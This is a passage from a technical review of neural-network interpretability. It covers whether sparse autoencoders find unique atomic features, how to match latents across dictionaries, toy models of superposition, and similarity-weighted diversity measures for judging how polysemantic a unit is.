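To test completeness, Leask and colleagues added latents from a longer list to a shorter one, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction error falls, the added latent supplied something the shorter list lacked. If it rises, the shorter list already had an equivalent, which is now counted twice. Latents whose direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the shorter list tended to reduce the error, so Leask and colleagues used this cutoff to identify new latents.

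In a comparison of two SAEs for GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the longer list were new relative to the shorter list of 768. One of them responded to "make sure", and the most similar latents in the shorter list had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the shorter SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the longer SAE's was only 0.29 higher. The shorter list had clearly left something out, as expected of a list half as long, but a much longer list might still be complete.

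Evidence that latents are not atomic is a bigger problem for anyone hoping that longer lists will help. Leask and colleagues took the directions from a list of 49,152 latents and trained another SAE to reconstruct them. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four for each direction. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. The meta-latents for rugby included ones for sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

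To check that the meta-latents making up a latent were informative, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of them and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs with lists of similar length. Many entries in the longer list therefore seem to be combinations of entries from a shorter one.

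Colored shapes show why this might happen. A blue square needs two active latents if the list has three colors and three shapes, but only one if the list has all nine combinations, so sparsity favors the list of combinations.

The Einstein example is less conclusive than it looks. Paul Ehrlich was also a famous German scientist whose name starts with E, so those parts don't identify Einstein. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in all the latents' directions, and the remaining 45% may include whatever makes Einstein a separate concept. Related concepts could also have similar directions without being compounds.

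Leask and colleagues recommend trying several list sizes and choosing whichever suits the task, which is similar to Kilgarriff's conclusion about word senses. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their experiments covered two language models and did not include very large SAEs.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there may be a single right list after all. Their theory makes three main assumptions:

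- **Linearity:** the activations for every input are exactly a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each of *M* features.
- **Sparsity:** no input uses more than *K* features, and the directions are distinct enough that one can recover the features from the activations.
- **Richness:** every combination of *K* features occurs, with strengths that vary freely enough that no simpler pattern describes them.

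Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that, under these assumptions, any other list that describes every input exactly is less efficient. No such list, whatever its length, can use fewer than *K* features per input. A list with fewer than *M* features must use at least 2*K* for some input, and a list with the same *M* and *K* must be the same list in a different order. They verified their results with the proof checker Lean. The theorem doesn't cover longer lists that use *K* features or more.

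The colored shapes show how much the theorem depends on rich inputs. The list of nine combinations uses one latent per input, while the list of six uses two. The theorem rules this out for rich inputs, but these inputs aren't rich, because no shape is both red and blue and every color is either fully present or absent. If the strengths of color and shape varied independently, a single "blue square" direction couldn't reproduce every mixture of the two. Much of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues is therefore about what the activations of real networks are like, which a proof can't settle. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prove that atomic features exist, and that one could take the strength of its conclusion as evidence against its assumptions.

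Real SAEs have too few latents and are trained on only some inputs. A second theorem implies that they should still find the most common features, and more of them as latents are added, if the number of active latents is right and each feature often occurs without any given other feature. Peng and colleagues explain this with the example of a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree somewhere else. That takes both "sidewalktree" and another word for the absence of a sidewalk, so separate words for trees and sidewalks would have been better.

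To test the theory, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, using 90 million texts. If the theory is right, many latents in a short list should reappear in every longer one. In the lists of 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents had a match in all five longer lists. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between directions, and no two latents could share a match. When they compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

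SAEs trained on different texts should also share their common features. Among SAEs with 16,384 latents, each trained on one of five text collections, 26% to 59% of the latents matched between any two. Some of the collections overlap, which may explain part of the agreement. But principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most, usually shared about 1% of its directions between the same collections, and at most 15%.

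These results are compatible with the 657 new latents in GPT-2, because a short list can be incomplete even if all its entries also appear in longer ones. Leask and colleagues measured how much of a longer list was missing from a shorter one, while Peng and colleagues measured how much of a shorter list still appeared in longer ones.

The figures are weaker evidence about whether the features are atomic. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles, an equal mixture of the two has a similarity of 0.707 with each. A "blue" latent in a short list would therefore match a "blue square" latent in a longer one at the 0.7 threshold, and the compound would be counted as the same feature.

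The third prediction, about splitting, is that a general feature that disappears as the list grows should return once the list is long enough to hold it alongside the specific ones. Peng and colleagues found an example among latents for words starting with "a". With 512 latents, one covered at least 88% of the words in each of four groups, those starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best general one covered all the "ah" words but no more than 39% of any other group, and separate latents covered the rest. With 131,072 latents, one again covered at least 93% of every group, and each group also had its own latent.

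The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the shorter lists use as many active latents as the longest list did. They suspect that most splitting comes from allowing too few active latents.

They explain polysemantic latents in a similar way, as mixtures of features that a short list has no room to separate. One latent in a list of 4,096 responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films, electrical transformers and mathematical transformations. The longest list had separate latents for these. (Someone who counts word forms as concepts might say that the original latent had only one meaning, as with latents that blend the senses of "bank".)

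The main limit of these tests is that they used only two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The tests examined that vector, not the internal layers of a language model. The two models also gave rather different feature lists. Only about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the longest lists, or 8%, had closely matching activations in both.

### Can a list contain both parents and children?

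Dorrell's analysis seems to contradict the third prediction. When the objective penalizes total activation, no optimal list can contain both "dog" and "labrador" unless their directions are identical. Because "labrador" is active only when "dog" is also active, the SAE can lower the penalty by splitting or absorption.

Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 and found none that broke this rule on the kind of text used for training, but some pairs broke it on French Wikipedia and computer code. A latent for French loan words, which are rare in English, was active throughout the French text, including everywhere that a latent for words like "as" was active. Whether one latent is the parent of another can therefore depend on the dataset.

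Both theorems can be correct, because they concern different objectives. Peng and colleagues assume an SAE that may use *K* latents without penalty, so if *K* is large enough, merging a parent with its child gains nothing. Dorrell's objective penalizes any additional activation. The absence of a "dog" latent from an SAE of that kind isn't evidence that the network has no such feature, because the objective would have removed the latent anyway.

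Even under Peng and colleagues' assumptions, a hierarchy leaves some freedom. Let *z*₁ and *a*₁ be the strength and direction of the parent, and *z*₂ and *a*₂ those of the child. For any number *c*,

*z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ = (*z*₁ + *cz*₂)*a*₁ + *z*₂(*a*₂ − *ca*₁).

The right-hand side describes the same activations with a different strength for the parent and a different direction for the child. If the two strengths are always equal when both are present, setting *c* to −1 makes the parent inactive whenever the child is active, which is absorption. Peng and colleagues exclude negative values of *c* by assuming that the child can be much stronger than the parent, in which case the parent's new strength would sometimes be negative. Positive values remain possible, and they change the child's direction without changing which inputs activate each feature. The theory therefore determines when each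 feature in a hierarchy is active, but not its direction.

### Matching one latent to several

These comparisons all need a rule for when two latents are the same, and requiring each latent to have a single partner works badly when one splits into three. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another with as little total work as possible. They give each latent a weight proportional to its mean squared activation, scaled so that the weights in each list sum to 1. They then compute a way to move the weights of one list onto the other, favoring moves between similar latents. The result shows what share of each latent's weight goes to each latent in the other list.

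Suppose a base64 latent splits into three, which take over 50%, 30% and 20% of its weight. If we consider only these four latents, the method assigns exactly those shares. The similarity between the original latent's activations and those of each part is the square root of that part's share, so about 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. With a cutoff of 0.7, only the first part would count as a match and the other two would count as new, although the three together cover the original completely. In full lists, some of the same weight can go to other latents, so the shares may be less exact.

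The answer depends on how similarity between latents is measured. Suvorikova and colleagues compare three measures: how closely the latents' directions align, how much they activate on the same inputs, and how similarly they affect the network's output. They prove that the first two can disagree completely, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. For example, a latent for letters and another for digits could have the same direction but never activate on the same inputs. Two latents at right angles can also have the same effect on the output if the later layers treat them alike.

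The share can also depend on which latent one starts from. Two SAEs trained on a tiny language model for children's stories each had a latent for words like "mom" and "dad". On stories about families, 98.75% of one latent's weight went to the other, but this made up only 54.76% of the weight that the other received. One could call them the same feature, or call the first a part of the second. The shares also differed significantly between family and animal stories in 91 of 120 tests. Suvorikova and colleagues say that these shares alone don't establish that two latents have the same meaning.

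### What a unique list would settle

Suppose the theory of atomic features is right and someone finds the list for a whole layer. Each neuron's activation is then a weighted sum of the features' strengths,

*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*z*ₘ,

where each weight *w* is the neuron's entry in that feature's direction. A researcher could count the features with large weights. If the list for unit 55's layer had separate entries for cats and cars, the unit would have at least two meanings, and coining the word "catomobile" wouldn't change that.

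*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs. By this definition, the inputs that activate a neuron form a concept, so every neuron has its own concept and is polysemantic only relative to the human vocabulary. A unique list of the features that make up the layer's activations would be a good reason to disagree, because "catomobile", a concept covering both cats and cars, would not be on it.

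The count would still need a cutoff for the weights. If a layer stores many more features than it has neurons, a neuron may have small weights on many of them, and someone has to decide which weights are large enough to count.

The list also wouldn't determine whether to count parents, children or both. Suppose a neuron responds equally to all dogs, and the list contains "dog", "labrador" and "poodle". The neuron has one meaning if only parents count, two if only children do, and three if both do. The weights don't determine which to count either, because a child's direction isn't fixed. In one version of the list, the neuron might have a weight of 1 on "dog" and 0 on "labrador". Setting *c* to 0.5 gives an equally good version in which the weights are 1 and −0.5. The neuron now has nonzero weights on both features, though its response to every picture is the same.

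A list with entries for knives, forks and spoons also wouldn't show whether they are related. Related features seem to have less similar directions as lists grow, so comparing directions may not reveal the relation. Among Peng and colleagues' latents for words with different two-letter beginnings, such as "ap" and "ad", the median similarity fell from 0.144 in a list of about 32,000 latents to 0.008 in one of 131,072.

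It may be better to look at which latents are active together. In their longest Gemini list, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one latent appeared to be the parent of another, including pairs that form a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. If "cutlery" turned up as the parent of knives, forks and spoons, that would be a reason, based on the network itself, to call unit A faceted instead of polysemantic.

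## Distinctions the network itself makes

The strongest case for calling polysemanticity a property of the network rests on comparing pairs of inputs, such as a picture of a cat and a picture of a car that activate unit 55 equally strongly. This comparison doesn't require a list of features, not even one learned from the network's activations.

1. The unit passes on a single number, which is the same for both pictures, so later layers can't tell from this number alone which picture caused it.
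2. Other units in the same layer have different activations for the two pictures.
3. Later layers use that difference, and the network gives the pictures different labels.
4. The network therefore distinguishes between the two pictures, and unit 55 ignores the distinction.

Someone who had never seen a cat or a car could check all of this by reading off activations.

This argument requires the two activations to be about equal. According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, different concepts often produce different average activations in the same neuron. If cats usually produced an activation of 2 and cars usually produced 5, later layers could often distinguish them by that number alone, and the argument would apply only where the ranges overlap.

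The difference in the other units also has to affect later layers, since a network may contain differences it never uses. Researchers can test this by removing units, as Ait Hou and Hwa did with GPT-2's sense-selective units. If their result holds up, a unit that responds to "bank" regardless of the word's meaning does not reflect a distinction that GPT-2 makes.

### Three features in two units

Nobody has the full list of features for a real network, so it helps to start with networks whose features the researchers chose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on lists of random numbers, where each number is one feature. The network has to reproduce the list after passing it through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are features.

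With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were rarer, because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. When every feature was always present, it stored the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

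In another version, ten features pass through five units that cut off negative values. When each feature was present in roughly 20% to 50% of inputs, the best networks gave three features a unit each and stored another three in the remaining two units. A simplified form of that arrangement shows how this works. Call the three features "cat", "car" and "die", let each be 0 or 1, and let [ ]₊ mean that negative results become zero:

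unit 1 = [cat + car − die]₊ and unit 2 = [die + car − cat]₊.

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 |
| Die | 0 | 1 |

Unit 1 has the same activation for a cat as for a car, but the next layer can still recover all three features:

cat = [unit 1 − unit 2]₊, die = [unit 2 − unit 1]₊, car = [unit 1 + unit 2 − 1]₊.

Every step of the argument holds here and can be checked with arithmetic. But when a cat and a die appear together, both units are 0 and the network detects neither. This hardly matters if the two rarely appear in the same picture.

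### Capacity

Adam Scherlis and colleagues measure this kind of sharing in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

*C*ᵢ = (*W*ᵢ · *W*ᵢ)² / [(*W*ᵢ · *W*₁)² + (*W*ᵢ · *W*₂)² + …].

*W*ᵢ lists the feature's weight on each unit, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sum in the denominator runs over all the features, including feature *i*. In the example, "cat" has weights (1, −1), "car" has (1, 1) and "die" has (−1, 1). The product of "cat" with itself is 2, with "car" it is 0, and with "die" it is −2, so the capacity of "cat" is 4 / (4 + 0 + 4) = ½. "Die" also gets ½ and "car" gets 1. The total is 2, the most two units allow.

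Capacity measures superposition, but it doesn't show which units are polysemantic. "Car" has a whole dimension to itself, yet both units respond to it and to something else. Rotating all the features together leaves every capacity unchanged but can change which units respond to what. In the earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees, both features have a capacity of 1, and each unit responds to both features.

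The measure is more useful for explaining when sharing dimensions helps the network. Scherlis and colleagues solve one small network exactly and find that it gives the most important features a full dimension each, ignores the least important and makes those in between share dimensions. This middle group exists only if the features have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis is high for a quantity that is usually zero and occasionally large. For a feature that is either absent or present at a fixed strength, with a random sign, kurtosis equals 1 divided by the fraction of inputs that contain the feature. Such features never share a dimension if they appear in a third of inputs or more.

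### Sharing by accident

Lecomte and colleagues found in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that networks can also develop polysemantic units when they have enough units to represent each feature separately. An earlier write-up of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how. The random starting weights make one unit a slightly better match for a feature than the others. A penalty on activations then shrinks the feature's smaller weights to zero, so usually only that unit ends up representing the feature.

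With *n* features and *m* units, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1/*m* chance of starting on the same unit. In about half of these collisions, the two features' weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and training drives at least one off the unit. In the other half the signs are opposite, so the unit is positive for one feature and negative for the other. The next layer can distinguish them by sign, so nothing pushes them onto separate units. The expected number of shared units is therefore about *n*²/(4*m*). For 256 features, that is 64 shared units if the network has 256 units, and still 4 if it has 4,096. Experiments over this range fitted the formula well.

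Two networks with the same features, data and number of units can differ in whether "cat" and "car" share a unit, because they started from different random weights. A list of concepts can't explain that difference, so the difference is good evidence that the network contributes something to polysemanticity.

It is less certain how often this happens in practice, because each training input contained only one feature. A commenter on the write-up predicted that the shared units would mostly disappear if features could occur together. The researchers agreed that the result depends on features not occurring together, but they consider this assumption fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely do.

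### Who chose the features?

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what counted as a feature. Elhage and colleagues say this is why they can study toy models at all. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) still treats each number in the input as one feature. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) points out that every toy model implicitly assumes a data-generating process.

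As in the multiplication network, whether a unit counts as polysemantic can depend on how the inputs are described. When two features share a unit with opposite signs, its activation is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is one feature if the list of features includes sums and differences.

The argument from pairs of inputs doesn't have this problem. If the unit is the only one in its layer, later layers receive no information about the input except *x*₁ − *x*₂, so they can't distinguish two inputs that give the unit the same value. In the three-feature network, later layers do distinguish two inputs that give unit 1 the same value. This is true whatever the inputs are called, because the claim is about two particular inputs, not two concepts. The argument therefore shows that a unit merges inputs the network separates, but not how many meanings the unit has.

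The data sometimes give a good reason to prefer the researchers' list. In the toy models, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are usually independent, but their sum and difference aren't, because when only one feature is present, the difference equals either the sum or its negative. If both features follow the same bell curve, however, their sum and difference are independent too, and the data give no reason to prefer either description. A bell curve has a kurtosis of exactly 3, the value at which sharing stops helping in the network that Scherlis and colleagues solved.

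The network may also merge features that the researchers list separately. Elhage and colleagues found that when two features always appeared together and there was no room for both, their networks stored a combination and discarded the difference. A unit that responds to both features would look polysemantic on the researchers' list, even though no later layer separates them. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* suggests that real datasets contain many correlations that people find hard to notice, including some from cameras or image processing.

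Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property of the input that would reliably get its own unit in a sufficiently large network. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It would probably exclude "catomobile", since a larger network is likely to have separate units for cats and cars. But a larger network might also have separate units for poodles and labradors, so the definition doesn't settle how finely to divide the category of dogs.

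### Splitting a unit by what drives it

In real networks, researchers can check whether a unit mixes signals that were separate one layer earlier, as InceptionV1 does with cars and dogs.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, tried this on the second-to-last layer of three ResNet image classifiers. For each of the 100 pictures that most activated a unit, they estimated how much every unit in the preceding layer contributed by multiplying that earlier unit's activation by the effect of a small change in it. They then used k-means to sort the pictures into two groups according to these contributions. One unit responded to shaggy dogs through one set of earlier units and to mazes through another. Another unit responded to both printed letters and orcas.

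These groups were better separated, by CLIP's measure of similarity, than groups based on activations in the unit's own layer. However, k-means always returns two groups here, and a few units seemed to have three meanings. CLIP also learned from human captions, so the better separation is evidence that the groups match human concepts, not that the network treats them differently.

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) replaced channel 1660 of a ResNet-50, which responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, with two copies. They removed the connections that mainly serve cauliflowers from one copy and the connections that mainly serve clocks from the other. A third channel corrects for anything counted twice, so the network's output stays the same.

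They did this for every channel that met their definition of polysemantic and tested the copies on new pictures. On average, a copy's activation was 114% or 125% of the original channel's for its own class and −9% or −21% for the other class. The two classes evidently depend on largely separate connections. Some of this separation is built into the method, which removes the connections that most favor the other class. A useful control would split a general dog channel into two breeds in the same way to see whether the copies separate less cleanly.

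Both of these studies used networks trained on human labels. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits units in DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. The method calculates the exact contribution of each earlier unit and uses a clustering algorithm that determines the number of groups automatically. Each group gets its own sub-unit, and the sub-units' activations always add up to the original unit's activation.

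A score for how similar a unit's top inputs are rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.9 for the sub-units. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%, whereas most of the SAEs tested lowered it. The sub-units also allow more precise interventions. In a captioning model, suppressing the sub-units associated with an object such as a cake left more of the other objects in the captions than suppressing whole units did.

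DUNE's number of sub-units still isn't a count of meanings, because it depends partly on the minimum group size that researchers choose for the clustering. The main comparison also uses layers eight times the original size. If that applies to DUNE as well as to the SAEs, units had eight sub-units on average partly because the researchers chose that size.

All three methods examine only the previous layer. If a unit merely copies an earlier unit that already responds to both cats and cars, both kinds of picture reach it through the same connection. The methods would then find a single group and misclassify the unit as monosemantic.

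### A tolerance in place of a word list

Almost any two inputs produce slightly different activations and outputs, so someone has to choose, between two extremes, how large a difference must be to count as a distinction. If every difference counts, a unit that responds equally to two photographs of the same cat ignores a distinction the network makes, and if only enormous differences count, no unit ignores any distinction. These extremes correspond to an inventory with one concept per input and an inventory containing only "thing".

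A network trained on ImageNet labels each dog breed separately, so by this argument a general dog unit is polysemantic, just as unit 55 is. Raising the tolerance may not separate the two cases. A confident classifier gives nearly all its probability to one label, so its outputs for a poodle and a labrador can differ as much as its outputs for a cat and a car.

The same difficulty affects comparisons of what drives a unit. Hesse and colleagues call a channel polysemantic if the contributions for two classes have a cosine similarity below 0.5. In channel 1660, the similarity between clocks and cauliflowers is 0.47, so a cutoff of 0.45 would have made the channel monosemantic. They chose 0.5 by hand, after checking that nearly all pairs of classes below it were far apart in WordNet. WordNet is a human-made word list, so the cutoff still depends partly on the human vocabulary it was meant to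 replace.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, sorted SAE latents by whether each one promotes a coherent group of words in the model's output. Their measures showed no natural cutoff, so they used the median values in one layer. Moving the cutoffs anywhere between the 25th and 75th percentiles changed the share of latents that passed in each layer, but it barely changed how the layers ranked by that share, with rank correlations of at least 0.95.

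### Separation that has nothing to do with meaning

A network may also separate inputs that people would not say differ in meaning. A network trained to tell morning photographs from evening ones would treat a morning picture and an evening picture of the same cat differently. A unit that responded to the cat at any hour would ignore one of that network's main distinctions. ImageNet classifiers separate cats from cars partly because people labeled the images differently, so that distinction is in the network but is not independent of human vocabulary.

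A unit's inputs can be just as misleading. The dog-head units that Olah and colleagues describe respond to both left-facing and right-facing heads through separate pathways, so a method that splits units by their inputs could well divide such a unit in two.

The network can also group inputs that another model separates. One ResNet-50 unit in the PURE study responds to toy windmills and to dogs' ears, apparently because both contain triangles. CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in separate groups, but the contributions from the preceding layer do not separate them. Dreyer and colleagues think CLIP is wrong here, and they ask whether the goal should be to separate inputs that look different or inputs the model processes differently. For this unit, the network's connections support a single meaning that a list of the objects it responds to would miss.

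Requiring both kinds of evidence would avoid some of these mistakes. Left-facing and right-facing dog heads arrive by different pathways but lead to the same labels. Two breeds lead to different labels but probably reach a general dog unit through many of the same fur and snout detectors. Cats and cars probably differ in both respects, but forks and spoons might too, if a unit received them from separate detectors in a network trained to label them separately. Whether that unit is polysemantic or merely faceted would still depend on whether forks and spoons are related, which neither kind of evidence shows.

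## What a vocabulary-independent measure would need

Counting concepts requires someone to decide whether forks and spoons are one concept or two. A measure could avoid that decision by treating relatedness as a matter of degree. Forks and spoons would count as nearly the same and dice and poetry as almost entirely different, so a unit's score would depend on how different its inputs are. People would still have to make some choices, but the score might no longer depend on how finely they divided the list of concepts.

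### Six requirements

1. Splitting a concept into nearly identical parts should barely change the score. Otherwise, a researcher can change which of two units counts as more polysemantic just by dividing cutlery into knives, forks and spoons.
2. Renaming concepts should change nothing. This may sound too obvious to need saying, but a score that compares pictures with phrases can violate it. In Gupta and Kumar's index, replacing "dog" with "canine" could change a unit's distinctness, although both words cover the same pictures.
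3. Researchers should take the similarity between inputs from the network under study, or else state where they got it. If they silently use another model's similarities, readers may mistake a property of that model for a property of the unit.
4. They should fix the test inputs in advance and report them, because a unit can seem to have one meaning in one collection of text and a different meaning in another, as neuron 221 in BERT did.
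5. They should calculate the same score for randomized data or an untrained network. If it comes out the same as for the trained network, it reveals nothing about what the network learned.
6. They should report results at several scales, from treating almost everything as alike to treating almost everything as different. Anyone who reports a single scale could have picked the one that gave the answer they wanted.

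Algebra can show whether a formula meets the requirements about splitting and renaming. The other four depend on what researchers do and report.

### Weighting a count by similarity

Ecologists have the same problem with species. Most of their diversity measures give six species of barnacle the same score as six species with almost nothing in common. *Measuring diversity* (Leinster and Cobbold, 2012) proposes a family of measures that accounts for similarity between species.

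For a unit, the calculation needs the response profile *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and a similarity *Z*ᵢⱼ for each pair of concepts, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For each concept *i*, add up the shares of all the concepts, each multiplied by its similarity to *i*:

(*Zp*)ᵢ = *Z*ᵢ₁*p*₁ + *Z*ᵢ₂*p*₂ + …

This is the average similarity between concept *i* and a randomly chosen strong response of the unit. The member of the family closest to the effective count is the diversity of order 1,

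*D* = (*Zp*)₁^(−*p*₁) × (*Zp*)₂^(−*p*₂) × …

If different concepts have no similarity at all, (*Zp*)ᵢ is just *p*ᵢ, and *D* is the ordinary effective count.

In an invented example, any two kinds of cutlery have a similarity of 0.8, while dice and poetry have a similarity of 0.1. For unit A, which responds equally to knives, forks and spoons, each (*Zp*)ᵢ is ⅓ + 2 × 0.8 × ⅓, or about 0.87, so *D* is about 1.15. For unit B, which responds equally to dice and poetry, each (*Zp*)ᵢ is ½ + 0.1 × ½ = 0.55, so *D* is about 1.82. B is more mixed by this measure, even though A responds to more of the inventory's concepts.

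If poetry is now split into equal shares of sonnets and haiku, with a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.1 to dice, B's score rises only to 1.84, whereas its ordinary effective count jumps from 2 to 2.83. Leinster and Cobbold prove that merging two identical species leaves the score unchanged, and the score changes smoothly as similarities change, so dividing a concept into nearly identical parts can't change it much. The formula doesn't use the concepts' names. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) notes that dividing a system into species may be somewhat artificial, and that the similarities make up for some of this.

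Taking similarity into account can lower the score but never raise it. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which applies the measure to the places shown in AI-generated images, wrongly says that the ordinary count is always smaller than the similarity-weighted count. Unit A is a counterexample, with an ordinary count of 3 and a similarity-weighted count of 1.15.

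The formula protects against splitting because it can discount distinctions between labels, but it can't restore distinctions that merging has removed. If the list contains only "thing", for example, both units score 1. Researchers who use the formula should therefore start with the finest list they have.

Anyone using such a measure must also choose its order, which determines how much rare concepts affect the result. For unrelated concepts with shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, order 0 gives the simple count of 3, order 1 gives the effective count of about 1.5, order 2 gives 1.2, and very high orders approach 1.1. Raising the order reduces the effect of stray images more gradually than setting a minimum share, which can make a unit's count drop to zero when someone divides its concepts into narrower ones.

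### Where A overtakes B again

Leinster and Cobbold suggest starting with a distance *d* between each pair and converting it to a similarity with

*Z* = *e*^(−*ud*),

where *u* sets the scale. A larger *u* makes everything less alike. They recommend plotting the result for many values of *u* instead of picking one. In the table below, *u* = 1 gives the similarities used so far.

| Scale *u* | Similarity within cutlery | Similarity of dice and poetry | Unit A | Unit B |
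|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.001 | 1.48 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.11 | almost 0 | 2.47 | 2.00 |
| Very large | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

At *u* = 0 the table matches the inventory that contains only "thing", and at very large *u* it matches the simple count. A overtakes B at a scale of about 6.2, where two kinds of cutlery have a similarity of only 0.25. Splitting cutlery can therefore still cause the reversal after weighting by similarity, but only if someone considers a fork and a spoon at least that different, and most people would probably consider them more similar.

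### Comparing inputs instead of concepts

Biologists who study bacteria often can't agree on how to divide them into species. The diversity of order 2 can be calculated without such a division, because it equals 1 divided by the average similarity between two individuals drawn at random. Leinster and Cobbold took this approach with DNA sequences to compare the gut bacteria of a lean child and an overweight mother. Which community was more diverse depended on the order when they treated different sequences as having nothing in common, but the child's was more diverse at every order when they used genetic similarity.

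The same method works for a unit. A researcher can sample pairs of inputs that strongly activate it, measure how similar the inputs in each pair are, and divide 1 by the average similarity. This treats each input as its own concept, the extreme at which the simple count became useless.

Several scores for units already come close to this. Bağcı and colleagues report each unit's clarity, the average similarity among the CLIP embeddings of the 30 inputs that activate it most. Their method, DUNE, had the best clarity of those they compared but the second-best two-cluster polysemanticity score, although both scores used the same embeddings. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) uses the mean and maximum distances between a neuron's examples, among other statistics. The mean is safer, since one stray example can determine the maximum.

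The MonoSemanticity score, from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), uses every image in a dataset instead of a fixed number of top ones. It averages the similarity over all pairs of different images, weighting each pair by the product of the latent's activations on the two images, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The published formula divides by the number of pairs. Under that formula, a latent that is active on few images would score close to zero however similar those images were, and the paper's top score of 1.00 would be impossible. The reported scores presumably come from dividing by the total weight instead, as the paper's description of a weighted average implies.

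The score matches human judgment reasonably well. Participants saw two sets of images and chose the one that seemed more focused on a single thing, and 79% of their answers agreed with the score. When the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, only 55.7% agreed, so small differences between units mean little.

Not every such score can be converted into a number of meanings. Ordinary neurons, unlike SAE latents, are rarely at zero, so after rescaling a typical image probably has a middling weight, and the score is then close to the average similarity of all the images in the dataset. The best ordinary neuron in each layer scored 0.01, which would convert to 100 meanings, but some of the gap between neurons and latents may reflect how often they are active rather than how many things they respond to.

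### Whose similarity?

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, calculated the MonoSemanticity score of the same latents with three embedding models. CLIP always gave the highest scores, followed by BLIP2 and then DINOv3. The scores differ because some models place all pictures close together. The average similarity between two pictures was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3.

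For a unit that responds to pictures at random, dividing 1 by these averages gives a count of about 1.9 with CLIP, 3 with BLIP2 and 14 with DINOv3. A researcher who used CLIP without correction would conclude that such a unit has fewer than two meanings. Reporting the score of randomly chosen inputs alongside each unit's score would prevent this mistake.

Filus and Pokuciński propose measuring similarity with an SAE trained on the network under study. The similarity of two pictures is the number of latents active for both, divided by the number active for at least one. A latent's score is the average similarity over pairs of pictures that activate it. For SAEs trained on DINOv3, this score ranked latents much as the MonoSemanticity score did, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings.

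This meets the requirement about where similarity comes from, but it makes the measure depend on the SAE's list of latents. Suppose two pictures of dogs both activate only the latents for "dog", "fur" and "grass", so their similarity is 1. If a longer list replaces "dog" with "labrador" and "poodle", and each picture activates a different one, the pictures share two of four latents and their similarity falls to 0.5. The lowest possible similarity also depends on the number of active latents. Pictures that activate a given latent all share at least that one, so the similarity between two of them can't fall below 1/19 if each has ten active latents, or below 1/127 if each has 64.

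The score also depends on what else appears in the images. Filus and Pokuciński explain that a latent for bird wings will tend to be active alongside latents for beaks and feathers, so the SAE produces similar activations for its images. A latent for the color blue would be active on images of skies, jeans and parrots, and would get a low score even if it responded only to blue.

### Ambiguous words without a list of senses

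Linguists have tried to measure ambiguity without a dictionary. In *Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context* (2020), Pimentel, Hall Maudslay and colleagues define a word's ambiguity as the entropy of its possible meanings. They treat BERT's embedding of a word in a particular sentence as the word's meaning there, and collect at least 100 such embeddings for each word from Wikipedia. If the embeddings are widely spread, the word is ambiguous.

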